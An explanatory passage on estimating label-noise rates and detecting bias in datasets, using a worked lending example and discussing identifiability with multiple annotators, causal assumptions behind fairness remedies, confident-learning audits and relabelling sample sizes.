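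The careful firm misfiles 10% of good borrowers and the careless one misfiles 50%. B's highest score is then 0.855, so the anchor method estimates e+ at 14.5%, about half the true average of 30%. If the lender knows that the error rate depends on the firm and estimates each firm's rate separately, it gets 14.5% and 52.5%, which are much closer to the true rates.

De Juan and colleagues say that assuming constant noise rates has worked well in practice, even where the rates may vary between examples. This gives some reassurance to people who train image classifiers, but less to a lender whose label errors are concentrated in one group or one firm.

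#### Several independent labels

If three clerks label each person independently, the lender can tell the two worlds apart. The clerks will disagree on the labels of 31.5% of people in group B in the first world, and will always agree in the second.

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are necessary and sufficient in general, if the labels are independent given the person's true label and features and have the same flip rates. With two classes, two labels are too few because there are three unknowns (e+, e- and the chance that the person is positive), and two labels provide only two independent numbers, such as how often both are positive and how often they disagree.

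For example, two clerks in the first world would produce the same pattern as two clerks in a world where 47% of B would repay, e+ is 28% and e- is 2%. With three clerks the patterns differ, but by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the lender would still need a lot of files to tell the two worlds apart. If the lender knew that all the errors were downward, two clerks would be enough.

The labels must also be informative, which for two classes means that the error rates e+ and e- don't add up to 1. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) objects that it is unclear what this condition requires of an annotator when there are more than two classes.

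If all three clerks copy the same faulty file, they will always agree, and label errors will look like a real difference between the groups.

Some methods need only one label per person because they also use the labels of the two most similar people. This requires all three to have the same true label. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that more than 99% of images meet this condition when similarity is measured with a model trained on clean labels, and roughly 80% when the model is trained on noisy ones. In the first world, three people from the same band would have the same true label only about half the time, so the method would treat ordinary differences in luck as label errors.

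### Every remedy assumes a source of bias

Jones and Glocker argue that, for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts of how it arose that fit the data equally well, and a remedy that is right under one account can be wrong under the other. They conclude that every method of reducing or measuring bias depends on causal assumptions, and they call this the "no fair lunch" problem.

They distinguish three sources of bias in medical images. Annotation disparities are differences in labelling, for instance when a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages. Prevalence disparities are differences in how common a disease is, perhaps because one group has less access to care. Presentation disparities are differences in how the disease looks, for instance because some hospitals refer patients for scans later than others.

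The first lending world has an annotation disparity, and the second has a prevalence disparity. Lowering group B's cut-off corrects the lender's mistakes in the first world but creates new ones in the second.

Some of the assumptions are ethical. Even if the lender knew that B really did have a lower repayment rate, the cause might be discrimination by employers. Jones and Glocker would have an expert decide which causes of a difference are unfair, then judge a model by how well it would perform on data unaffected by those causes. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a lender should ignore the effects of someone else's discrimination, and better labels wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

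The argument also applies to testing. A popular remedy removes information about group from a model's internal features. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing information the model would have used makes its predictions worse. Developers who use the method are therefore assuming that the bias in their training data will be absent when they deploy the model. If they test it on records with the same bias, even a successful correction will appear to make the predictions worse.

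### An audit that weakened as the bias grew

Parikh and colleagues tried to detect bias without correct labels by applying confident learning to each pixel of an image. In their experiment with shrunken outlines of women's faces, they counted a pixel as a suspected error when the recorded outline conflicted with a confident prediction. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no added errors, 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the women's outlines, and 15.0% when they shrank half. The rate for men stayed around 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

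Shrinking every woman's outline produced a weaker signal than shrinking half of them. In the audit of both sexes together, the suspected error rate was 2.1% with no added errors, 7.6% with half the women's outlines shrunken and only 3.1% with all of them shrunken. In that last case, the model had learned to draw small outlines for women, so its outlines no longer differed from the labels.

This result makes sense because the audit detects inconsistent labels. When half of the outlines are wrong, similar faces have conflicting labels, but when all of them are wrong in the same way, the data look much as they would if women's faces really were smaller.

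Checking the predictions against correct outlines solved the problem. The suspected error rate for women then rose steadily, from 2.3% with no added errors to 18.4% with every outline shrunk, while the rate for men stayed near 2%.

An auditor who gets a weak signal can't tell whether the labels are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, although Parikh and colleagues say that moderate bias, which the audit handles well, is the most common kind in practice. In one set of skin photographs, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered any labels. They say the difference could reflect harder images or a different style of annotation.

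### What a relabelled sample buys

Checking some of the labels provides the missing information, and a small sample can be enough. About 23% of B's recorded defaulters would repay in the first world, and none would in the second. If the lender checks the paperwork of 12 randomly chosen recorded defaulters from B, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one good borrower in the first world.

Measuring the flip rate takes more work. To estimate a rate of 0.3 to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the lender needs

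1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

truly positive people in each group. Because half of B would repay, it would have to check about 650 random files to find that many. In a group where only 10% are positive, it would have to check more than 3,000. If the lender is sure that all the errors are downward, it can check only recorded defaulters, and about 226 files give the same precision.

A margin of 5 points is enough in the running example, where any estimate of e+ between about 23% and 37% gives the right decisions. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. The difference between two groups' flip rates is less certain than either rate, with a margin of about 7 points. If the rates vary across five clinics, the lender or hospital needs 323 true positives per group from each clinic, or 1,615 per group in total.

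The calculation assumes that the new labels are correct, but a second doctor who works from the same incomplete notes may repeat the first one's mistakes. Li and colleagues add that few datasets include both noisy and better labels along with each person's group, because of privacy, legal risk and the cost of expert labelling.

### When nobody can check the label

A lender can also produce its own trustworthy labels by approving people in the two disputed bands, keeping careful records and seeing how many repay. In the first world 60% would repay, and in the second 42% would.

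A court can't find out which defendants reoffend by releasing all of them, because it would still learn only about the offences that police detected. Surveys of victims and offenders can help to estimate how much crime goes unrecorded, but they don't reveal which defendants reoffended. Researchers can therefore only give ranges, as Fogliato and colleagues do.

Complaints raise the same problem. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) studies how to use people's reports to identify groups that a system harms. It notes that how often harmed and unharmed people report can't be determined from the reports alone. Suppose a group reports 1.5 times as often as the population average, and its unharmed members report at the average rate. If its harmed members report at twice the average rate, half of the group was harmed. If they report at three times the average rate, a quarter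 was.
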